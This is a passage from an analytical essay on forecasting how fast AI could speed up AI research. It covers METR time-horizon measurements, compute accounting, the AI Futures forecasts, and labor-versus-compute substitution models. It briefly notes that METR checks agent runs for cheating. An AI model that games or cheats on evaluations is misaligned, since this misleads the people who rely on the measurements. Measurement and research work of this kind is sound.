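Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case. In the usual formula, an AI's capability is A × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. In their alternative, it is min(A, T) × T, so better algorithms stop helping once A reaches T. If T stays at 100 while A rises from 10 to 1,000, capability grows 100-fold under the usual formula but only tenfold under the alternative, because increases in A beyond 100 have no effect.

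Labs may not be limited to this kind of progress, though. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have developed algorithms suited to large runs because they expected the runs to keep growing. If compute were fixed, they would have a reason to look for different ones. Ho also notes that models improved in the year before February 2026, possibly because of better data, even though training compute didn't grow much.

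### Training, experiments and running AI workers

A FLOP total for a whole lab combines three uses of its chips.

| Use of compute | What the lab gets from more of it | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | More capable models | Total FLOP per run |
| Experiments | More or larger tests of ideas | FLOP per experiment, and number of experiments |
| Running AI workers | More copies, faster copies or longer thinking | FLOP per second |

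Final training runs use a small part of an AI company's compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that they used only 10% of OpenAI's compute for research and development in 2024. Someone who treats all of that compute as one training run overestimates the run tenfold, which is a quarter of Davidson's gap when measured in orders of magnitude. In a comment on his update, Crox acknowledged that he had imagined a single run taking something like half of a company's compute budget, when the actual share may be closer to 5%. Labs might still be able to afford the training runs in his scenarios on their own, but they would have to pay for much more than those runs.

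The total can also hide a large shift between uses. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that internal coding agents' share of its research compute had grown 100-fold in six months. If its total research compute grew at 3.3x a year, it rose about 1.8-fold in that time, while the amount used by coding agents rose about 180-fold. Neither number measures the growth in research effort, because the first leaves out the shift toward AI labor and the second leaves out the people and experiments that the research still needs.

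Arguments stated in FLOP also need separate estimates of how much compute better algorithms save in training models and in running them. Davidson estimated that a human-level AI would take 10^36 FLOP to train and 10^16 FLOP per second to run, both with 2020 algorithms. If the training run lasts four months, the same hardware can then run about 10 trillion copies. This assumes that better algorithms reduce the compute for training and running AI by the same factor. If they reduce training compute by a factor of a million but running compute by only a factor of a thousand, the number of copies falls to 10 billion.

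Labs can also make up for a smaller training run by using more computation to run the model. OpenAI found that generating 100 solutions to a math problem and choosing the best one helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. Davidson thought that extra computation of this kind could make the training run needed for full automation 10 to 1,000 times smaller. When he included this effect in his forecasting model, full automation came about five years sooner.

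But longer thinking uses chips that could have run more AI workers. If each worker needs 100 times as much computation, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many workers. A forecaster who accepts the smaller training run but still assumes the original number of workers is counting the same chips twice.

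## Judging forecasts stated as task time horizons

Unlike a FLOP total, a time horizon measures what the finished AI can do. A horizon of one working week means the AI should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person a week. To predict takeoff from horizons, a forecaster has to assume that the trend will continue for tasks much longer than anyone has tested. The forecaster also needs a way to convert a horizon into the share of research that no longer requires people.

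### How METR measures a horizon

METR first times people on its tasks. Its Time Horizon 1.1 suite, released in January 2026, contains 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task comes with full instructions, and a program scores the results. METR hires professionals with about five years of experience on average, asks them to work as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that each task typically got about four attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timings and used an expert's estimate instead.

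An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR checks the runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

ln(p/(1−p)) = c − s log₂(t)

Here p is the probability that the AI succeeds, and t is how long the task takes a human. The constant c reflects the AI's ability, and s reflects how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the t at which p is 0.5, and the 80% horizon is the t at which p is 0.8.

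Suppose that an AI has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and that its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. Its odds are 1 to 1 at 40 hours and 4 to 1 at 10 hours, so its 80% horizon is 10 hours. A 99% chance of success requires odds of 99 to 1, which it reaches only on tasks that take a person about 24 minutes or less. An AI that can do "a week of work" may therefore be dependable only for much shorter tasks. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

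The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so METR can't fit its top and bottom separately. As METR (2026) explained in January, an AI that gets better at tasks it usually fails can end up with a lower 80% horizon, even if it is no worse at easy tasks. Forecasts that use the 80% horizon depend on this less reliable part of the fit.

### What the hours measure

The hours in a time horizon measure a task's difficulty in one person's working time. An AI with a 40-hour horizon doesn't need to run for 40 hours. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

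METR times people who are new to each task, as a freelancer or recent hire would be. Someone who already knows the project would often need less time, so a horizon of one week doesn't mean the AI can do what an experienced employee gets done in a week.

METR excludes tasks that split trivially into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour math problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. But it doesn't measure how many people could share the tasks that remain. A task rated at 40 hours might be a debugging job in which each fix reveals the next problem, or a program that five people could build together in two days. Multiplying a horizon by the number of copies therefore doesn't give the length of project the copies could complete together. A thousand AIs with 40-hour horizons can do a thousand 40-hour tasks at once, but they may be unable to plan a 40,000-hour project, divide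 it up and fit the parts together.

A 50% success rate could mean that the AI succeeds on half of its attempts at every task, or that it always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the others. Actual results fall between the two. GPT-5, whose time horizon was then about 2 hours and 17 minutes, was tested on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

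This limits what a lab can gain from retries. If failures were random, five attempts would raise a 50% chance of success to 97%. With GPT-5's pattern of failures, no number of attempts would solve much more than two thirds of the tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found the same clustering across METR's data. In 83% of cases, an AI's repeated attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed, compared with the about 60% they would expect if attempts were independent.

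### Where the trend stands

METR's original 2025 measurements showed horizons doubling about every seven months since 2019, and later data showed faster growth. On the Time Horizon 1.1 suite, GPT-4 (2023) has a horizon of about 4 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) has a horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she called her forecast much too conservative, though she didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

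The interval was so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. Only 31 tasks in the suite took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. By May it was warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

On November 20, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), using a suite that adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year. The longest horizon is now at the top of Cotra's January range.

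The table shows how long the time horizon would take to grow from one working week (40 hours) to one working year (2,000 hours) at each of METR's growth rates. The increase is 50-fold, or 5.6 doublings.

| Source of the trend | Doubling time | From a week to a year |
|---|---|---|
| Models since 2019 | 196 days | 36 months |
| Models since 2023, original suite | 165 days | 31 months |
| Models since 2023, Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days | 24 months |
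| Models since 2024, Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days | 16 months |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 20 months |

A forecaster who starts the trend in 2019 therefore expects year-long horizons in late 2029, and one who starts it in 2024 expects them in early 2028.

### Tasks that need judgment

The same update included tasks on which AIs did much worse. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its researchers score the results. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

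A likely reason is how labs train their models. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes, has produced large gains in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. It is harder to use where success is hard to define or slow to confirm. For example, someone who chooses a research direction may not know for months whether the choice was good.

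METR had seen signs of this gap in earlier work. Its agents did worse on messier tasks, and their success rates dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Horizons may differ by several orders of magnitude between fields, although METR found similar exponential trends in several of them.

AI research includes work that resembles METR's software tasks, but also deciding what to do and judging whether it succeeded. If a lab's researchers spend 70% of their time on the first kind of work and 30% on the second, a week-long horizon describes only the 70%. Even unlimited horizons on coding would then speed up the whole job by at most about 3.3 times, until AIs also improved at the rest.

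### Whether equal multiples are equal steps

METR's chart uses a logarithmic scale, so a rise from 3 minutes to 30 minutes looks the same as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether these steps are equally hard for AIs, using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs.

METR fits its curve by assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated each task's difficulty from which AIs could solve it. Their only assumption about how difficulty relates to human time was that longer tasks are, on average, no easier. They found that difficulty for the AIs barely increased as human time rose from 2 to 30 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose with each doubling roughly as METR assumes.

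An AI could therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon by getting only a little better, while the next tenfold increase took much more progress. When Nguyen and Fithian predicted results on tasks they had left out of the fit, their method did better than a version of METR's on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. The two methods nearly agreed for the strongest AIs, so the flat region is no reason to discount recent horizons.

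Nguyen and Fithian also calculated a general ability score for each AI, which doesn't depend on converting difficulty into hours. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. So METR's chart may be a better record of how ability has grown than of how many hours of work an AI can handle.

This matters most for tasks longer than about 30 hours, the longest in the data Nguyen and Fithian used. Difficulty may not keep rising by the same amount per doubling. It could flatten again, for example if an AI that can manage a one-month project already has most of the skills for a four-month one. A small improvement would then quadruple its horizon. Difficulty could also rise more steeply, and horizons would then stall even if AIs kept improving at the same pace. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential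 growth so far, but their result undermines the idea that each future doubling must represent the same amount of progress.

For some kinds of work, the time a task takes humans may not predict how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that human time had little relation to AI success in understanding videos, and a study by Mertens and colleagues that found a weak relation across a broad range of jobs.

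### Errors in the human times and the choice of tasks

METR treats the time a human takes on each task as exact, although the figure may come from two or three successful attempts or from an estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, recalculates the results with this uncertainty included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

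The horizons were less certain. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of a task that some people failed. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 40 hours could really be 17 hours or 92.

Doubling times are more stable because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same number doesn't change how fast horizons grow. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it only shifts the dates by a little over four months at the current pace, which is small compared with the other uncertainties in a takeoff forecast.

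ErnestScribbler couldn't test for one possible error that would affect the estimated growth rate. METR may have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks. The hardest tasks would then look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and the true doubling time would be shorter than METR estimated.

The choice of tasks seems to matter more. When METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. The estimated time horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. Analysis choices also matter, and METR (2026) found that they matter more as AIs solve most of the suite. Correcting one modeling mistake lowered the estimates for recent AIs by up to 20% and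 affected those for older AIs less.

### Choosing a horizon that counts as full coding automation

The AI Futures Model uses task time horizons to predict when an automated coder will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

Each forecaster first chooses the horizon an AI would need to reach this point. The model then estimates the effective compute needed to train an AI with that horizon, based on how quickly horizons have grown so far. Finally, it simulates the growth of effective compute, including the effect of AIs helping with the research, to find when a lab could train such an AI.

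The required horizon and the shape of the trend are both hard to establish. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo at first required an 80% horizon of three years. He lowered this to one year in April because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, as Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. He also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. His median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

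The model also has an option for faster-than-exponential growth, in which each doubling of the horizon takes less effective compute than the one before. One reason to expect this is that an AI may need many new skills to go from one-day to two-day projects but few to go from one-year to two-year projects.

This choice matters a lot. For example, suppose an AI has an 80% horizon of 10 hours and the next doubling takes 3.6 months. In the last column, each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

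| Required 80% horizon | Months needed, constant doubling time | Months needed, each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month of work | 15 | 13 |
| 1 year | 28 | 20 |
| 3 years | 33 | 22 |
| 100 years | 51 | 28 |
| No limit | never | 36 |

With a constant doubling time, a forecaster who requires a century-long horizon waits almost two years longer than one who requires a year. In the last column the difference is eight months, and the horizon becomes infinite after three years. The faster-than-exponential option therefore makes the required horizon much less important, but the forecast then depends on the 10% figure, which is just as hard to measure.

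Past data don't settle which curve the horizons follow. METR found in March 2025 that an exponential curve fit the horizons since 2019 much better than a hyperbolic one, which rises to infinity at a definite date. But *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) found that four reasonable curves fit the newer suite's data about equally well and give very different forecasts. Moss also argues that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. The forecasters state their requirement as an 80% horizon, so a tenfold error in the starting point would shift the date by about a year at the current pace.

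Forecasters can also count the same acceleration twice. Time horizons have doubled faster since 2024 than before. This could be because each doubling needs less effective compute, or because effective compute has grown faster, partly thanks to AI help. A forecaster who attributes all of the acceleration to the first cause and then adds a speedup from AI help will predict too early a date.

The forecasters admit most of these problems. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), they say it isn't clear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They added two other ways to set the requirement, one based on AI companies' revenue and one based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They prefer the one based on uplift.

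In a simple version of that method, Kokotajlo puts the current uplift at 2x and assumes that the uplift minus 1 doubles every five months. An automated coder corresponds to 20x, so the uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Starting from August 2026, that gives a date of May 2028. Requiring 32x instead delays the date by only three and a half months, so the method is less sensitive to its end point than the horizon method. However, it depends on estimates of present uplift, for which the main evidence is surveys like Anthropic's.

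All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters find somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs for each method. The forecasters' overall medians in August were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Eli Lifland. Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

### Converting horizons through the spread of task lengths

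In Tadepalli's account, each increase in the horizon automates some of the remaining work, with no single horizon at which AI takes over. The amount automated depends on how much of AI research consists of long tasks.

The conversion rests on four assumptions:

1. The time a human expert needs is the right measure of a task's difficulty.
2. An AI can do every task up to its horizon and none beyond it.
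3. Tasks count in proportion to their hours, so one 100-hour task counts as much as a hundred one-hour tasks.
4. Above some length, the hours follow a Pareto distribution, in which each doubling of length leaves the same fraction of the remaining work.

If H₀ is the share of hours in tasks longer than some starting length h₀, the share left to people when the horizon reaches h is

H = H₀ (h/h₀)^(−k)

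The tail index k measures how rare long tasks are. Tadepalli estimates it at 1.31 from human completion times for 96 METR tasks. The plausible range is 0.52 to 1.87. At k = 1.31, each doubling of the horizon multiplies the human share of the work by 2^(−1.31), or 0.40, which automates about 60% of the remaining work. The table starts from a horizon at which people still have to do half of the work.

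| k | Remaining work automated per doubling | Human share after 1 doubling | After 3 doublings | After 5 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 30% | 35% | 17% | 8% |
| 1.31 | 60% | 20% | 3.3% | 0.5% |
| 1.87 | 73% | 14% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

Three doublings take about 11 months at the current pace. If people do the remaining work no faster than before, research can then go at most 6 times faster with the lowest k, 30 times with the central estimate and 98 times with the highest.

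These 11 months assume that training compute keeps growing. By the estimate Tadepalli uses, better software accounts for only 46% of the growth in horizons. In a takeoff without additional chips, a doubling would take nearly 8 months and three would take almost two years. (Tadepalli uses the slower rate to test whether progress could accelerate on software alone.)

The weakest input is the Pareto index k. METR chose its tasks to test AIs, and long tasks are expensive to create and to time. A lab's real work may include many more projects that last for months. If so, k is too high for AI research, and each doubling would automate less than 60% of what remains. The Pareto assumption also has to hold for tasks much longer than the longest METR task in the sample.

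The second assumption is also too simple. Tadepalli supports it with a model by the philosopher Toby Ord, in which an AI has a constant chance of failing per hour of human task time. But in that model, an AI with a 40-hour horizon still fails 29% of 20-hour tasks, so people would have to check its work and sometimes redo it. The model also leaves out short tasks that AIs can't do. For example, an experienced researcher may take ten minutes to see that an experiment is pointless, while an AI with a week-long horizon may still miss it. If such judgments make up 10% of research hours, the human share can't fall below 10% however long the horizon gets, so research can speed up at most tenfold.

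With a direct record of research work, forecasters wouldn't need to convert from task lengths. Tadepalli points out that Anthropic has sorted its own model research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each one. Anthropic has published only totals, so outsiders can't use the ratings to check whether longer tasks are harder to automate. METR has said that working out a speedup from a time horizon would require much richer data, such as screen recordings or logs from code editors.

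### The latest forecast

The AI Futures Project's newest forecast relies much less on horizons. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 10, 2026), all the forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They will consider this milestone reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

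Their biggest reason was a METR report on how fast Anthropic is improving its models, which they take to mean that AI has sped up progress 1.7-fold. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. When they keep only the simulations that match this speedup, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. The date is later if the simulations must also match a 1.2-fold speedup in May.

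They compared this with several simpler extrapolations, none of which uses time horizons. Extending the automation levels that Anthropic has published gives late 2027, and extending what staff say about their own productivity gives mid-2028. A projection of research taste, meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, gives July or September 2027.

Horizons alone would suggest a later date. At 3.6 months per doubling, a one-week horizon in November 2026 becomes about three months by the end of 2027. If the 80% horizon is a quarter as long, as in the earlier example, it will be about three weeks, far short of the year Kokotajlo required in April for an AI that only automates coding. For the 2027 forecast to be right, horizons must start doubling much faster, or an AI with a much shorter horizon than he thought necessary must be able to replace the best researchers.

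## Converting faster labor into faster AI progress

If AI lets a lab's staff work four times faster, the lab's models will improve less than four times faster. The staff still have to run experiments on the same chips, and part of the improvement comes from training larger models, which faster staff don't speed up. Greenblatt's April 2026 post for Redwood Research about Anthropic's survey includes a short conversion that accounts for both limits.

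The first step turns labor into research progress, meaning progress on better algorithms:

research progress = (serial labor acceleration)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

Both inputs, labor and compute, are multiples of what the lab would have without AI's help. The exponents add up to 1 because a lab whose staff and chips both ran twice as fast would do everything twice as fast. The result is the pace of research at one moment and doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find. With four times the labor and the same compute, research goes 4^0.55, or about 2.14, times as fast.

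The second step accounts for growth in training compute. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to this growth. In an ordinary year, algorithmic research then contributes eight months of progress and larger training runs contribute four. If research goes 2.15 times faster, it contributes about 17 months. The training runs still contribute four, so the year's total is 21 months of progress, an AI progress multiplier of about 1.75x.

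Applying the same steps to the 2.83x that Kwa derived from Anthropic's code output gives 1.77x for research and about 1.5x for AI progress. Greenblatt's own guess of 1.55x for labor becomes 1.2x for AI progress.

Kwa stops after the first step, estimating that Anthropic's research and development would double in speed at about 3.5x labor. Greenblatt includes the training runs and estimates that doubling the speed of progress would take about 5.3x labor. Both figures come from the same formula, but they differ in whether "progress" means research alone or the improvement of the models.

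### How much the weights matter

Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and also considers labor exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. He trusts this type of formula only for increases of less than about 30x in either input. The table shows the AI progress multiplier for each exponent, with compute unchanged.

| Serial labor acceleration | Exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
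| 1.55x | 1.1x | 1.2x | 1.2x |
| 2.83x | 1.2x | 1.5x | 1.7x |
| 4x | 1.3x | 1.8x | 2.1x |
| 40x | 2.4x | 5.4x | 9.2x |
| Labor needed to double AI progress | 21x | 5.3x | 3.7x |

Even a perfect measurement of labor acceleration would therefore leave a lot of uncertainty about AI progress. If labor is 4x faster, the progress multiplier could be anywhere from 1.3x to 2.1x.

The result also depends on the two-thirds share of progress assigned to algorithms. In the estimate Tadepalli uses for time horizons, better software accounts for only 46% of progress. With that share, 4x labor makes AI progress about 1.5x as fast, and doubling its speed takes about 8x labor. As Greenblatt understands it, the AI Futures Project's model, which has somewhat different constants, also requires around 8x labor for a doubling.

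### Anthropic's much higher requirement

In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress would take an uplift roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. If the observed uplift was the 4x from its survey, the required uplift would be 40x. But at 40x, Greenblatt's formula gives 5.4x faster progress, and even a labor exponent of 0.3 gives more than a doubling. The exponent would have to be about 0.25 for a 40x uplift to exactly double progress.

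Anthropic hasn't published its method, so outsiders can only guess how to reconcile the numbers. Greenblatt suggests the survey may mostly record people's general impressions. If so, Anthropic may expect to reach 2x when the same survey gives 40x, whatever the true labor acceleration is then.

Anthropic could also have meant the gain on top of normal speed. If the true figure was 1.5x, the gain was 50%. Ten times that is a 500% gain, or 6x normal speed, which is close to what Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project require.

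A third possibility is that the uplift covers only part of the job. Anthropic wrote that the acceleration was concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment. Suppose engineering takes half of researchers' time, and AI speeds it up 40-fold without helping with the rest. If a Cobb-Douglas function combines the two kinds of work, the serial acceleration is 40^0.5, or 6.3x, again in the same range.

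Later events make the literal reading harder to believe. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic had told investors by early November that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. To meet the threshold, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. On the literal reading, real uplift would have had to grow about tenfold in seven months. It seems more likely that Anthropic used "uplift" in a looser sense in April, or that its conversion was too pessimistic.

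### When compute grows too

The calculations so far hold experiment compute at the level the lab would have had without AI. That is the right comparison for an AI progress multiplier, but it doesn't show the lab's total rate of progress. Kwa points out that tripling compute each year raises research effort by 3^0.45, or about 1.6x, without any help from AI. If compute grew 8-fold over two years while labor acceleration reached 3.52x, research effort would be 5.1 times as high as at the start. Only the doubling that comes from faster labor would count toward Anthropic's threshold.

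The split is less clear if AI leads a lab to buy more chips. Faster researchers have more ideas to test, so each additional chip is worth more to them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to expand its research compute in proportion to AI's uplift. He applies Greenblatt's formula to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which attributes about 80% of the company's recent acceleration to AI. He puts AI's share below half once the extra compute is included.

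For example, if labor acceleration and compute both double, research goes twice as fast. Labor alone would raise the pace by 46%, so the other 54 percentage points depend on the new chips. An estimate of AI's direct effect should leave those points out, but a forecast of what happens once AI is useful should include them, provided the lab can get the chips.

### The ceiling on what labor can do alone

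Greenblatt's formula is a Cobb-Douglas function, in which more labor always helps, however few chips there are. The CES function also allows values of σ other than 1 between labor and compute. With Greenblatt's exponents as weights, σ at 0.5, compute unchanged and labor multiplied by L, it simplifies to

research progress = 1/(0.45 + 0.55/L)

As L grows, 0.55/L approaches zero, so the research speedup can't exceed 1/0.45, or about 2.2x. This is Amdahl's law for a job in which 55% of the work speeds up. After the second step of the conversion, the AI progress multiplier can't exceed about 1.8x. For any σ below 1, the maximum research speedup is 0.45^(−σ/(1−σ)).

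| σ | Research with 4x labor | With 40x labor | With unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4x | 1.4x | 1.4x |
| 0.5 | 1.7x | 2.2x | 2.2x |
| 0.7 | 1.9x | 3.8x | 6.4x |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 2.1x | 7.6x | no ceiling |
| 2 | 2.4x | 15x | no ceiling |

With 4x labor, the results for σ between 0.5 and 2 are close enough that errors in measuring uplift would hide the difference, but with 40x labor they differ by a factor of seven. A lab could therefore find that Greenblatt's formula fits its current staff and still be badly wrong when applying it to a fully automated workforce.

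A σ of about 0.55 would also make Anthropic's statement correct on the literal reading. Labor at 40x would then give about 2.5x research, and so 2x AI progress. (That this σ equals the labor exponent is a coincidence.)

The ceiling applies to a fixed amount of compute. At σ = 0.5, a lab with unlimited labor would double its research pace by doubling its chips. Under Cobb-Douglas, doubling its chips would raise the pace by only 37%. A low σ therefore limits takeoffs that rely on better software alone but makes additional chips more valuable.

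### Opposite estimates from the same four labs

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each cover one lab in one year. Over that decade, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The more easily a lab can use compute in place of people, the more its compute per employee should rise in response. They estimated σ as the percentage rise in compute per employee for each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute.

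This gave the σ of 2.58. Compute per employee had risen by more than prices had changed, so wages fell as a share of spending, as expected if compute can replace labor.

The second model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the leading models. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each FLOP became cheaper. As experiments became more expensive, labs spent a larger share of their money on them and a smaller share on wages. This suggests that labor couldn't replace experiments, the opposite of what the falling wage share suggested in the first model. The estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

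Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they estimated each lab's training compute and assumed that research used a third as much in every lab and every year. They took that ratio from a news report on OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, even though that number is one of the two inputs in the second model. They acknowledge that the estimate of roughly zero could be badly wrong for this reason.

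The ratio is also in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's experiments in 2024 used nine times as much compute as its final training runs, not a third as much. The two sources may define training differently. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect σ, but a change in the ratio over the decade would.

Other inputs are rough too. Staff numbers include people who don't do research, and many wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. When Whitfill and Wu used only data from 2020 onward, the first model's estimate fell to 1.49. With a different calculation of compute prices, it fell to 0.89, while the second model's estimate stayed near zero.

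In theory, a σ of 0.89 implies a ceiling, as does any value below 1. But with a compute weight of 0.45, that ceiling is nearly 800x, so it makes little difference whether σ is 0.89 or 1 when converting an uplift of 4x or even 40x. The important disagreement is between values near 1 and values of 0.5 or less.

The first model has better data, but if it were the right model, adding the size of training runs to the analysis shouldn't have changed the answer, and it changed it completely. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. They ask labs to publish how much compute goes to experiments, broken down by area and over time.

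Even good data of this kind would describe labs that hired more people of roughly the same speed and ability. A researcher who thinks faster or chooses better experiments might replace more compute than an extra colleague would. Kwa's argument that σ is probably at least 0.5 doesn't establish how well labor substitutes for compute either, because his σ is between coding and researchers' other work. A lab could easily substitute one of those for the other and still be short of chips.

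### What AI researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that each employee was replaced by 30 AI copies with the same skills, thinking 30 times as fast. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its usual rate, and the copies would run on additional chips.

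| Researcher | Normal progress and how long it would take | Implied speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years in 2; 10 years in 4 to 5; 30 years in 10 | 1.5x; 2x to 2.5x; 3x |
| 2 | 5 years in 1.5 | 3.3x |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20x |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3; 10 years in 3 to 4 | 10x; 2.5x to 3.3x |
| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1 to 2 | 3x; 5x to 10x |

Greenblatt's formula also gives an estimate for the same scenario, although the scenario is outside the range where he trusts the formula. With a parallelization penalty λ of 0.4, 30 times as many workers equal a serial speedup of about 3.9x. Multiplying this by the thinking speed gives 117x. The AI progress multiplier is then 9.5x, or between 3x and 19x if the labor exponent varies from 0.3 to 0.7. This range nearly matches the researchers' guesses. With σ at 0.5, the multiplier would be at most 1.8x, and only the first researcher's three-year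 estimate is that low.

Yet most of the five named compute as the main bottleneck. One said that experiments were already queuing for chips, so more labor wouldn't speed things up enormously. They still expected large speedups because they thought abundant labor would get more out of each chip. AI workers could remove subtle bugs, watch experiments constantly and stop the unpromising ones early.

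They would also move to work that needs less compute. Coding time, rather than chips, usually limits small experiments. One researcher said the same of fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a particular use, and thought a lab with more labor could make many more specialized models. Others mentioned improving training data and scaffolding, the software and prompts that turn a model into an agent.

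The researchers disagreed about how much time these changes would save. The first expected experiments to finish only 5% faster if the AIs used smaller scales wherever possible, while the third expected a tenfold speedup. One problem with small experiments is that some methods work only in large models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, may not have improved GPT-2 even though it worked well on GPT-3. A lab that tested it only at small scale might have given up on it.

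Progress on work that needs little compute may also run out. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system that depends on two processes, each using half of the compute. If AI improves only one of them, the system can become at most twice as efficient. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can also at most double in speed. So moving labor to work that needs little compute could raise the effective σ for a year or two, before the lab again needs large experiments.

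The five interviewees are too few to establish a typical view. Forethought found them through its own contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect relatively quick progress. The interviews are useful mainly for showing why a shortage of chips on one project doesn't imply an equally low σ for a whole lab.

### Measuring efficiency with experiment compute

Time logs don't measure how well researchers choose experiments. Two researchers might each spend an hour designing a test of the same idea, with one test needing 10 hours on a chip and the other 20. The lab would learn twice as much per hour of chip time from the first test, even though both took the same amount of work to design.

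*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this skill directly. Its eight research tasks include choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The AI being tested proposes experiments and interprets the results, while Claude Opus 4.8 writes the code for every participant, so better coding can't raise a model's score. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on a single H100.

The 24 human experts worked with the same coding AI and limits. They had recently been at organizations including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and spent 4 to 16 hours beforehand reading about their task's field. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison.

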